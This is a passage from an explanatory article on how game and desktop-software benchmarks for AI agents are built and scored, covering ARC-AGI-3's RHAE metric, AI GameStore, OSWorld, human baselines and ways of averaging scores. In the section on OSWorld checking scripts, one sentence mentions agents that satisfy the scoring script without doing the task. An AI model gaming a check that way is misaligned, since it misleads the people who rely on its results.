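The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check that the games differed from each other, they compared the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as probably too similar.

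Suppose two games each need a 400-line solution, for a total of 800 lines. The pair fails if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both. If the two solutions share 300 lines, a combined program needs 500 lines. That is 37.5% shorter than 800, so the pair passes, even though three-quarters of each solution also works in the other game.

The threshold is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest possible solution to either. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, the combined program can be 50% shorter than their total length only when they are equally long and one program of that length solves both games. Programmers rarely find the shortest solution, so the practical test may catch a few more cases. But it is still a test for near-duplicates, so the variety of ARC-AGI-3 depends much more on the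 designers' judgement.

### Testing whether random play can win

A game that an agent can win by pressing buttons at random reveals little about the agent's ability, so the foundation's developers tested the games with a program that pressed buttons at random. The program was not supposed to beat any level in a first run of up to 50,000 steps. In a second run of a million steps, it had to fail every level after the tutorial. A third run, also of a million steps, covered all levels and also helped the developers find crashes and other bugs.

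Random runs can miss a rare lucky win, so the developers also analysed the games' structure. Their software recorded each distinct state of a level and which action led from one state to another, merging routes that ended in the same state. It could then use this map to calculate, or at least set bounds on, the probability of winning by chance. The developers' limit for this probability was one win in 10,000 attempts.

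The paper illustrates the method with the first level of ls20, where the probability of random play winning is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit. This is probably because the first level is a tutorial that the designers meant to be easy, accepting that random play might occasionally beat it.

That explanation is plausible, but it does not quite fit the foundation's stated rules, which explicitly exclude tutorials only from the second run. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to "a level" without exception, and the first run was meant to show that no level could be won by accident. If an attempt at this level of ls20 took 100 actions, 50,000 steps would allow 500 attempts, and random play would win once or twice on average. Either the developers exempted tutorials from all the rules, or they accepted ls20 despite the rules. The game's age may have contributed, since it had already appeared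 in a preview in 2025.

This has little effect on an agent's score, because the first level counts for less than any other and ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule, RHAE, gives very little credit for a win that takes far more actions than a person needs. The developers' choice to set their limit for completely random play matters more, because an agent that guesses but ignores buttons that do nothing will win more often.

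### How the preview games gave way to search

The preview had shown how effective such agents could be. In July 2025 the foundation released three games, including ls20, and held a contest judged on three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), its account of the first 30 days, acknowledges that some of the games were "too friendly to random search".

The four entries that completed the most levels were all of a type that the organisers labelled "smart random":

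| Entry | Levels completed | Actions used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. In one game, it clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Blind Squirrel kept a map of the states it had visited and avoided actions that changed nothing or led back to earlier states. Both agents learned something, but StochasticGoose still used about 14,000 actions for every level it completed.

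Counting actions reduced the advantage that the games gave search agents, though a search agent still came first. An entry called Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed only five levels, but it needed just 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%, more than three of the four search agents. In official tests on the full benchmark, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical person.

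### Adapting popular games with a language model

AI GameStore is far easier to extend. Ying and colleagues began with Apple's lists of the 100 most popular games in each of five categories in 15 countries. They count these as 7,500 games, but there were probably far fewer different titles, because hits appear on several countries' lists. They also took 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games.

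The candidates were games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then screened them for use as short tests. A game had to be understandable within a few minutes, produce a numerical score, be simple enough to write in JavaScript and require little specialised knowledge. Poker was excluded because it requires too much specialised knowledge, and 100 games remained after the screening.

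Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. After automated tests removed some bugs, one of the researchers played the game and described what was wrong in ordinary English, and the model revised the code. Each game took an average of 4.7 rounds of feedback and revision. Ying and colleagues say each game took about 30 minutes, but in one place this figure covers the whole process and in another only the human part. Either way, a small team could produce thousands of games in a few months.

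Rebuilding the games means the researchers do not have to distribute copyrighted software. It also lets every game run in a web browser and pause while a slow model computes its next move. The levels are new, so a model cannot have memorised them. Its training data may well have covered the original games, but this did not always help. In the rebuilt *Angry Birds*, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, without allowing for gravity, or away from the targets.

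To check that the new versions were faithful, the researchers asked 25 people to compare the ten public games with video clips of the originals and of unrelated games. On a scale of 0 to 100, the participants rated the similarity of the rules at 86 for the originals and 17 for the unrelated games. Players in the main experiment rated their enjoyment of the games at an average of 52 out of 100, which is a little disappointing for a benchmark meant to represent games that people play for fun.

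For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 people online. Each person played ten games, once each, so about ten people played any given game. Each of the seven models, all from late 2025 or earlier, played every game three times. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score (8.26% in a more detailed table), using a type of average that is strongly affected by very low scores. On 30–40% of the games, the models scored below 1% of the human median. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant, so the experiment cannot show which was best.

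Slow reactions do not seem to be the main reason. On games that required little precise timing, the models averaged between 5.9% and 8.2%, about the same as on the full set.

AI GameStore's games also give little room to test how an agent works out unfamiliar rules. The models received a written description of each game. Annotators rated the games from 0 to 5, and the average was 0.52 for the need to discover hidden rules and 0.20 for the need for memory. Only three of the 100 games depended mainly on discovering rules, and none depended mainly on memory. AI GameStore therefore tests how well agents play games already explained to them, whereas ARC-AGI-3 concentrates on working out what the game is.

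Ying and colleagues also report that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.46% on the ten public games when run in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work with tools. Opus 4.5 had scored 5.91% on the same games with the original software. The score more than doubled, but both the model and the software had changed, and ten games are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the older result runs from about 2% to 17%, which includes the new score. The public games also require more than twice as much planning, on average, as the full set. The result suggests that the 8.5% is out of date but doesn't show by how much.

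### Using ordinary software

The most direct way to test whether an agent could do office work is to give it office tasks. OSWorld, a benchmark released by Tianbao Xie and colleagues in 2024, contains 369 tasks in real programs, including a web browser, an email program and the LibreOffice suite. For example, the agent might have to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. The tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to the same starting point for each attempt.

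Universe had offered similar access to a computer, but OSWorld avoids two of its problems. Most office programs wait for the user, so a slow agent is at less of a disadvantage than in a racing game. OSWorld also does not need to read a score off the screen, because the researchers wrote a script for each task that inspects the result, such as the contents of a saved file. This lets the agent choose its own method, which matters because most office programs offer several ways to do the same thing.

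The scripts also make this approach laborious. A game usually keeps its own score, but a spreadsheet program doesn't record whether the user has finished the accounts. Someone has to prepare the files for every task, decide what counts as a correct result and anticipate the forms it could take. The successor, OSWorld 2.0, reports two scores.

Language models have read manuals and forum posts about common programs, just as an experienced office worker has used them before. A high score on tasks in these programs is good evidence that an agent can be useful in an office, but weaker evidence that it could cope with a program nobody has written about. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test the second ability. A designer interested in both abilities would do better to use both kinds of test than to look for one environment that measures everything.

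### Signs of a bad environment

Designers can catch many faults before they test a single serious agent. The following are warning signs:

- A random program wins, or a slightly improved one does. The improved version should at least remember which actions had no effect, since agents of that kind did so well in the ARC-AGI-3 preview.
- Later levels only enlarge the first one. If a solution to level one works on level six with more repetitions, the extra levels test patience.
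- The test levels closely resemble the practice levels. In the 2018 General Video Game AI contest, a standard learning agent scored 61.5 on a hidden level that was very similar to one it had practised on. On the game's other two hidden levels it scored −1 and 0.3.
- Telling the agent the rules makes no difference, in a game that is supposed to test discovery. The designers of *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 such games, tried this with a Gemini model. It won 18 games without the rules and 69 with them, so finding the rules was indeed the hard part. Had the score stayed at 18, the difficulty would have lain elsewhere, perhaps in planning or in remembering a long history.
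- A simple search program does as well as the most capable agents. This may be acceptable if agents cannot experiment on a copy of the game, but designers should find out before they describe it as a test of reasoning.
- People all give up at the same point. The ARC-AGI-3 developers looked for such points in their records and watched replays to see what had gone wrong, which was often an unclear rule or a sudden jump in difficulty.
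- Success depends mainly on fast reactions or awkward controls. Comparing results on slow and fast games, as AI GameStore's designers did, shows how much this matters.
- The name or the artwork gives the answer away. A key beside a locked door tells any reader of English what to do, and a language model has read a great deal of English.
- The recorded result differs from what happened. Designers should replay known wins and known failures and confirm that the software scores each of them correctly.

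## Scoring play in one environment against human players

After an agent plays a game, the designer has to turn the record of its play into a number. Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels of a five-level puzzle game but gets stuck on the last. On two of the levels it finished, it took twice as many actions as a person would. The designer could reasonably score this attempt at 80%, 67%, 47% or 37%, depending on what the benchmark should reward.

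### What a designer can count

The game's own points are the easiest measure to record, and they distinguish a good attempt from a slightly better one. A raw total means little by itself, so benchmark designers usually convert it into a human-normalised score. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for game-playing models, uses AI GameStore's scale, where the median person scores 100. An agent that gets 300 points where the median person gets 3,000 therefore scores 10. Points also depend on what the game's makers chose to reward, and they may have given more points for collecting coins than for reaching the exit.

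A stricter rule records only whether the agent finished. This is easy to understand, but an agent that failed at the last step gets the same score as one that never got started. Partial credit distinguishes the two, but somebody has to decide how much each step is worth. *VISTA* reports both a success rate and an average progress score for one set of tasks.

Neither figure shows how much trial and error an agent needed, but a count of its actions does. StochasticGoose completed the most levels in the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest, but it used about 14,000 actions per level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a turn in which the agent sends the game a command. Tool calls and reasoning steps do not count, so an agent that thinks for an hour before pressing a key uses only one action.

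Time and money are harder to compare. A model's speed depends partly on the hardware its provider assigns to it, and the human cost depends on what one counts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run of OpenAI's model cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, on the semi-private set, the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. The people in ARC Prize's tests received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also priced the electricity that a human brain would use, at 0.067 cents per game. The human cost is therefore about 19,000 times higher if one counts wages rather than energy.

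### Checking success in desktop software

OSWorld scores each task with a script that inspects the result. For example, if the agent has to add up the receipts in a folder and enter the total in a spreadsheet, the script waits until the agent stops or runs out of steps. It then opens the saved spreadsheet and compares the cell where the total should be with the correct figure.

Such a script can fail good work if the agent put the right total one row lower, in a place the instructions allowed, or saved the file in a format the script does not read. It can also pass bad work if it checks only the total and the agent deleted two receipts along the way. Some tasks are complete before the agent does anything, such as switching off a setting that was already off. Tasks on live websites are also at risk because a page may change after the designer records the expected answer.

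Designers can find many of these errors by running the script on an untouched machine, on correct solutions from several people, and on solutions deliberately made to fall just short. These checks help less when an agent looks for ways to satisfy the script without doing the task.

Partial credit can greatly change an agent's score on desktop tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the benchmark's offline set with partial scoring. These results don't show that Astra is three and a half times as good, because they differ in the scoring rule and the set of tasks as well as the model.

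The scoring rule alone could account for a gap of this size. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, each with five equally weighted steps. If it completes two tasks and four of the five steps in each of the others, it scores 20% for full completion but 84% with partial credit. Some of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Astra may well be a difference in ability, but measuring how much would require testing both models on the same tasks under the same scoring rule.

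Which rule is more useful depends on the reader. A developer can learn a lot from an agent that gets four-fifths of the way through most tasks, but an employer who needs finished accounts may care only about the 20%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3's rule, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), combines completion with action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

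level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, with a weight of 1 for level one, 2 for level two and so on. It cannot exceed the total weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight of all levels. The designers took the idea from a robot navigation measure that considers the length of a robot's route as well as whether it arrived.

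The attempt described at the start of this section works out as follows, with human baselines of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 actions:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Human ÷ agent | Squared | Weight × squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | – | 0 | 0 |
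| Total: 15 | | | | | 5.5 |

The agent scores 5.5 ÷ 15, or 36.7%. Without squaring, the weighted sum would be 7 and the score would be 46.7%. If only completion counted, the agent would get 10 of the 15 weight units, or 66.7%, which is also the maximum score for any agent that fails level five. A plain count of completed levels would give it 80%.

*ARC-AGI-3* compares actions level by level because the longest levels would dominate a total for the whole game. In vc33, one of the public games, level six takes about 50 actions and level one fewer than five. Early levels also get less weight in the score, since an agent may pass them by luck.

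These weights depend on how many levels a game has. The last level carries 29% of the weight in a six-level game but only 18% in a ten-level one. In *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that uses RHAE for games with 20 levels, the first five levels together carry 7% of the weight. The benchmark's headline figure covers only those five levels, and the score for all 20 is reported separately.

ARC Prize also affects scores by stopping an agent at five times the human action count. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the resulting loss as negligible, because an agent that finishes a level exactly at the limit earns only 4% for it. That is true of the level itself, but agents have to play the levels in order, so one that runs out of actions on level two can't score on level three, even if it could have played it efficiently.

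### Where the cap applies

Without a cap, one lucky shortcut could outweigh all the other results. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds an exploit that takes two, the squared ratio of human to agent actions is 100.

ARC Prize has published two versions of the cap. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio h ÷ a to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.3225. The paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 115%. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 16, the level scores 1.3225 under the formula and 1.15 under the text.

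Descriptions of the scoring software support the lower figure. ARC Prize (2026) says in its release notes that version 0.9.7 raised the cap on the level score from 100% to 115%. *VISTA*, which used the official scorer, gives a formula that squares the ratio first and then applies the cap. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which tested an agent called SARBLOH on the public games, also gives 115% as the maximum. The formula in the paper almost certainly puts the square in the wrong place.

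The difference matters only when an agent is fast on some levels and slow on others. Suppose an agent finishes all five levels of a game, matching the human baseline on the first three, taking 40 actions instead of 30 on level four, and comfortably beating the baseline on level five. It would score 93.3% with a cap of 1.15, 99.1% with a cap of 1.3225, and 88.3% with the original cap of 1.

*Witness* explains that, because the game score is limited, a fast level can make up for a slow one but never for an unsolved one. For example, in one run SARBLOH left 40 of the 183 levels unfinished and scored only 59.4% overall, even though it reached the maximum on 62% of the levels it finished.

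### Where the human baseline comes from

For the 2025 preview, ARC Prize collected data from people who played on its website. It did not use this data for standard scores, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, because some people might have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded game was not necessarily their first attempt.

For the full benchmark, ARC Prize therefore used the first-time players at its test centre, about ten for each game. Its participant counts range from 458 to 486, and it has also rounded the number to 500. It did not tell participants that the study was related to AI. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. They could restart the current level at any time, and some did so after finding a solution, to complete the level more efficiently. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

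ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the "upper median" number of actions among the people who completed it. If two people are in the middle, it uses the one who took more actions, so the baseline comes from third place among either four or five finishers. Different people may set the baseline for different levels of the same game.

The baseline includes the actions people took while working out what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* compares it with two other figures for each level: the fewest actions any first-time player needed, and an estimate of the fewest needed by somebody who already understands the game. The difference between these two figures shows roughly how many actions even the most efficient beginner used for exploring.

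### The change from second-best to median

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player's result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the top performer was left out to exclude flukes. Each level's score was capped at 1, so an agent earned nothing extra for beating the baseline. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median and the cap to 1.15 on 14 April 2026.

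ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. First, in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could prevent players from achieving the lowest action count, so a baseline set by one very efficient player partly measured luck. Second, a person could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score less than 100%, because strong results on the other levels could not make up for the weak one. ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

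The new rule changes nothing on levels that only two or three people finished, because the upper median finisher is then also the second-best. If ten people finish, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. The rule is therefore more lenient mainly on levels that many people completed, which tend to be the early ones with little weight. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the final level would have the same baseline under either rule.

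Half a percentage point was a large difference for the models of early 2026. Between the launch scores listed by The Decoder and the revised paper of 20 April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0.37% to 0.40%, GPT-5.4 from 0.26% to 0.20%, Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to 0.50%, and Grok 4.20 from 0% to 0.10%. Opus moved from third place to first. The new rule cannot explain every change, because it can never lower a score and GPT-5.4's score fell. Something else must also have changed, so comparing the two sets of scores does not isolate the rule's effect.

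Anyone quoting an RHAE score should therefore give its date. ARC Prize also replaced the versions of 15 public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which compares several agents on the benchmark, leaves out two agents from the preview contest because they had played older versions.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished. A typical person falls short of 100%. In the data ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The public games are also easier than the rest of the benchmark.

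In ft09, four of the ten players completed all six levels. Of the other six, one completed three levels, two completed two, one completed one, and two completed none. Even if every player had been perfectly efficient on the levels they finished, the cap on scores for unfinished games would have limited the ten players' average to 46%. The player in the middle of the group could have scored at most 29%.

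The launch slogan, 100% for people against less than 1% for AI, therefore compared two different measures. The human figure is the share of games that at least one person in a group could finish, while the AI figure is one system's efficiency score, with unfinished levels counted as zero. Scoring both the same way would still have favoured people by a wide margin, but their average would have been well below 100%.

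### Is thinking free?

RHAE does not count the work an agent does between actions, which can be enormous. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program imitating the game it is playing, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The agent can use as many as 2 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, on a single game. Even if an agent tries thousands of moves inside its own copy of a game, RHAE counts none of them. The people at the test centre had no scratch pad and could not run code.

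In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that one could also count time, computing power or risk, and calls its decision to fold them all into a single action count "opinionated". It argues that counting actions penalises blind trial and error and lets people and machines be compared directly. An agent that takes fewer actions also faces fewer dangers. ARC Prize later added that most benchmarks measure only the computing resources a system uses, whereas action counts show how much experience it needed.

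This is a good defence if the aim is to measure how quickly an agent learns from experience, which is close to Chollet's aim. An agent cannot work out what an untried button does by thinking alone, so it still has to choose its experiments well. In many real tasks, a wrong action also does far more harm than a long pause. But this defence does not show that the agent is efficient overall. ARC Prize partly addresses the objection by plotting each score on its leaderboard against the cost of the run.

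A run with more reasoning can cost less. In one of ARC Prize's set-ups, Astra's run with reasoning switched off cost $49,791, almost twice as much as its run at the highest reasoning setting, probably because an agent that thinks before acting wastes fewer turns.

### Does squaring exaggerate the gap?

In March 2026, the month of the launch, ARC Prize changed how its software scores each level. Since 9 March, it has squared the ratio of the person's action count to the agent's. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person now scores 1% on a level instead of 10%. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking one and a half times as many earns 44%. ARC Prize argues that without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which would make clearly inferior play look respectable.

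momom2, a pseudonymous critic, objected that the metric punishes anything below the human level and hides anything above it, so that in practice it comes close to a yes-or-no test. The first half of this goes too far, since an agent slightly slower than the baseline still gets most of the credit. But squaring does more than stretch the scale, because it can change which agent wins. Take an agent that completes all five levels of a game with twice the human number of actions, and another that matches people on three levels and then gets stuck. Without squaring, the first wins by 50% to 40%. With squaring, it loses by 25% to 40%. A buyer who mainly needs the job finished would probably prefer the agent that loses.

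The launch scores were very low mainly because the models completed few levels, not because the scoring squares each ratio. Any level completed within the action limit earns at least 4%, so a model with a total score of 0.5% completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. Without squaring, that model could have scored at most about 7%, because an average of ratios can never be larger than the square root of the average of their squares.

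The second half of momom2's complaint has become more important as agents have improved. With a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The cap hides most of that advantage, since an agent reaches it with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. ARC Prize found that the strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, although it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. *VISTA* therefore also reports total actions, to distinguish agents with the same RHAE.

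The number of completed levels is also worth reporting because, as *OPINE-World* points out, a higher score can come from shorter solutions or from reaching later levels. With a limit of 400 actions per game, its agent completed 141 public levels and scored 66.0%. A rival called baseline1 completed 146 and scored 63.7%. Which agent did better depends on whether one values completing more levels or using fewer actions.

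### Are paid volunteers typical?

The human players were paid volunteers in one city, not a random sample of people. But ARC Prize says they were members of the public with varied jobs, incomes and levels of education, and that it did not select them for skill at puzzles. It also describes each group of about ten as small and uncontrolled.

It is unclear which way the selection and payment of players bias the baseline. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through games without much effort, and only people who finish a level count towards that level's baseline. Both rules make the standard more demanding, especially on late levels that few people reach. In ft09, for example, the baseline for the last level comes from the four strongest of ten players. However, the $5 bonus rewarded people for finishing a game regardless of how many actions they took, and players with a reason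 to use fewer might have set a tougher standard.

Small samples are probably a bigger problem than relying on volunteers. When only two people finish a level, one of them sets the baseline, and a different pair might have needed half as many actions. Squaring would turn that difference into a factor of four in an agent's score for the level, unless the cap applied. ARC Prize has published all 342 recordings from the public games, so other researchers can recalculate those baselines and check how much the scores depend on who played.

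## Combining scores from many environments

Once each game has a score, the designer has to combine the scores into one result for the whole benchmark, and the choice of average can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a typical person scores 100 on each of four games, agent A scores 5, 5, 5 and 4,000, and agent B scores 60 on each. A's mean score is about 17 times B's, but its median score is one-twelfth of B's.

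### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw points cannot be added across games because every game has its own units. A match of Pong ends with a score between −21 and +21, while a pinball game may award thousands of points for one bounce, so the pinball score would dominate their sum. Multiplying every pinball score by ten might also change the ranking of agents, even though none of them had played differently.

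Human-normalised scores remove the units. AI GameStore's scale has one reference point, the median person's score. Researchers who work with the Atari games usually use two reference points, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, explain. Random play counts as 0 and an average person as 1:

normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random).

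The second reference point, the score from random play, matters when zero is not the lowest possible score. In OpenAI's Pong comparison, the agent scored +17 and people scored −11. Dividing 17 by −11 gives a negative number, although the agent did far better. If random play loses every point and scores −21, subtracting that score from both results before dividing gives 38 ÷ 10, or 3.8 times the human level.

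Normalising can also produce enormous numbers. In a game where people barely outscore random play, the denominator is small, so a modest gain in points becomes a huge gain in the normalised score. Scores as high as Agent A's 4,000 do occur. On the Atari game *James Bond*, two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues compared scored above 50, or 5,000 on the scale used here.

### How the averages differ

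| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,004 | 60 |
| Median | 5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 26.6 | 60 |
| Interquartile mean | 5 | 60 |
| Share of games above human level | 25% | 0% |
| Average shortfall from human level (lower is better) | 71.25 | 40 |

The mean puts A far ahead because of one game. The median, the middle score when the scores are ranked, avoids this problem, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median.

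The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. Doubling the score on any one game has the same effect on it, whether the score goes from 5 to 10 or from 4,000 to 8,000. B's relative lead also doesn't depend on how well people played. If people had scored ten times as much on the fourth game, both agents' normalised scores there would be a tenth of what they are, and both geometric means would shrink by the same factor. With a plain mean, an unusually weak group of human players on one game can change which agent wins.

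The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing learning algorithms, and apply it to individual runs. With ten runs on each of 26 games, this means discarding the lowest 65 and highest 65 of the 260 scores and averaging the other 130. The result draws on more scores than the median does, and a single outlier cannot dominate it. But the lowest quarter contains the scores from games the agent cannot play, and anyone measuring general ability should be reluctant to discard those.

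A count of games above human level is easy to explain, but an agent that scored 99% of the human level on every game would get zero. The measure that Agarwal and colleagues call the optimality gap keeps more information, because it measures how far each score falls below the human level. Scores above that level count as no shortfall. The optimality gap is probably the best of these single figures for general ability, since a high score on one game cannot make up for failure at another, but it is useless for comparing agents that beat people at nearly every game.

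Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. At a score of 50, the share is 25% for A and 100% for B. At 100, it is 25% for A and 0% for B. When two curves cross like this, we can't use any summary to say which agent is better without first deciding which level of play matters. The researchers found such crossings among the Atari algorithms. IQN seemed better than Rainbow above twice the human level and worse below it.

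### The floor under a geometric mean

Ying and colleagues chose the geometric mean for AI GameStore because scores across many games can be heavily skewed. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, however well the agent did elsewhere, so they raise every score below 1 to 1. They also lower any score above 10,000 to 10,000.

The choice of floor has a large effect on the geometric mean. An agent that scores 0, 60, 60 and 60 gets 21.6 with a floor of 1 but 12.1 with a floor of 0.1. Nobody could tell which floor is right by watching the agent play, because the difference between 1% and 0.1% of human performance hardly matters.

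In AI GameStore, 30–40% of the games are at the floor. If all of those scores were actually close to zero, a floor of 0.1 could have lowered the best model's score from 8.5 to roughly 4. The 8.5 is also not typical of any kind of game. If a third of the games are at the floor, the others must have a geometric mean of about 25 to give an overall score of 8.5. This fits the paper's report that models mostly reached 10–30% of the human level on games where they made any progress. The share of games at the floor and the typical score on the rest are more informative than the 8.5.

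### How many runs are enough

An agent's score also varies by chance. A learning algorithm starts from random settings and tries random actions, so training it twice on the same game can produce agents that play quite differently. Researchers have usually trained few copies because training takes so much computing time. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

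Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this matters on Atari 100k, a test that gives an algorithm only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Published comparisons mostly relied on three or five runs. The researchers ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small groups of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm DER may well be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. A dependable median would require around 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, comparing an algorithm with itself could show an apparent difference of 20%. Small samples also shifted the median systematically. For one algorithm, using five runs instead of 100 changed the expected median by about a third of that algorithm's apparent lead over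 a competitor.

Some of the errors came from differences in how agents were scored, not from luck. Researchers usually report how an agent plays at the end of training, but the developers of an algorithm called CURL used a procedure that picks out the highest score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

They address the uncertainty by publishing an interval, calculated with a stratified bootstrap. Suppose an algorithm has ten runs on each game. For each game, a computer draws ten results at random from those ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear twice and others not at all. It then calculates the average for the whole benchmark. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. The method worked well with as few as ten runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

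*AI GameStore* (2026) reports 95% intervals based on three runs of each model on each game. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies the stratified bootstrap to 56 Atari games, with 50,000 repetitions. It also has only three runs per game, so its intervals may overstate the precision. More runs are expensive with today's models. ARC Prize reported a cost of $26,098 for one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so ten runs would cost about $261,000.

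Error bars also differ in what they represent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has plotted one standard error on each side of the mean for the question-answering tests it runs itself. These bars are only about half as wide as a 95% interval.

An interval from repeated runs also doesn't account for the choice of games. It shows how much the average might change if the same agents played the same games again, which is what a researcher comparing two Atari algorithms needs. A designer who treats a hundred games as a sample from a much larger range has to resample the games as well. For agent A, drawing four games at random from its four, with repeats allowed, misses the fourth game 32% of the time, and its mean then falls from 1,004 to 5.

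### Estimating difficulty and ability together

All of these averages are awkward to use when agents have played different games. Suppose P and Q have one game in common:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 73% | 50% | not played | 61.5% |
| Agent Q | not played | 73% | 50% | 61.5% |

The averages are equal, but Q did better on the game they both played, and game 3 was harder for Q than game 2. Q is probably the stronger agent. Item response theory turns this reasoning into a calculation. It came from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

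In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, each agent has an ability C and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

An agent whose ability equals a game's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. If all three slopes in the example are 1 and game 2 has difficulty 0, then P's ability is 0, Q's ability is 1, game 1's difficulty is −1 and game 3's difficulty is 1. For the missing results, the model predicts that Q would score 88% on game 1 and P would score 27% on game 3.

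With more data, no set of abilities, difficulties and slopes fits the observed scores perfectly, so a computer searches for the closest fit. This requires enough overlap between the tests to connect them. If P and Q had no game in common and no third agent linked them, nobody could tell whether Q had faced harder games or played worse.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known current use of the method is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 scores were available, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so a plain average would have compared models on quite different tests. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Games are a small part of the index. It includes BALROG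 (a set of games for language models), chess puzzles and both versions of OSWorld, but not ARC-AGI-3 or AI GameStore.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike a human-normalised score, an index of 150 therefore does not measure how a model compares with people. A model's index can also change when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

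A benchmark's slope affects how well it distinguishes between models. Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty very well. Far from that difficulty, all models score close to 0% or 100%, so the benchmark is nearly useless for comparing them.

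Epoch has since changed how it fits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible abilities for each AI model, and Epoch publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval.

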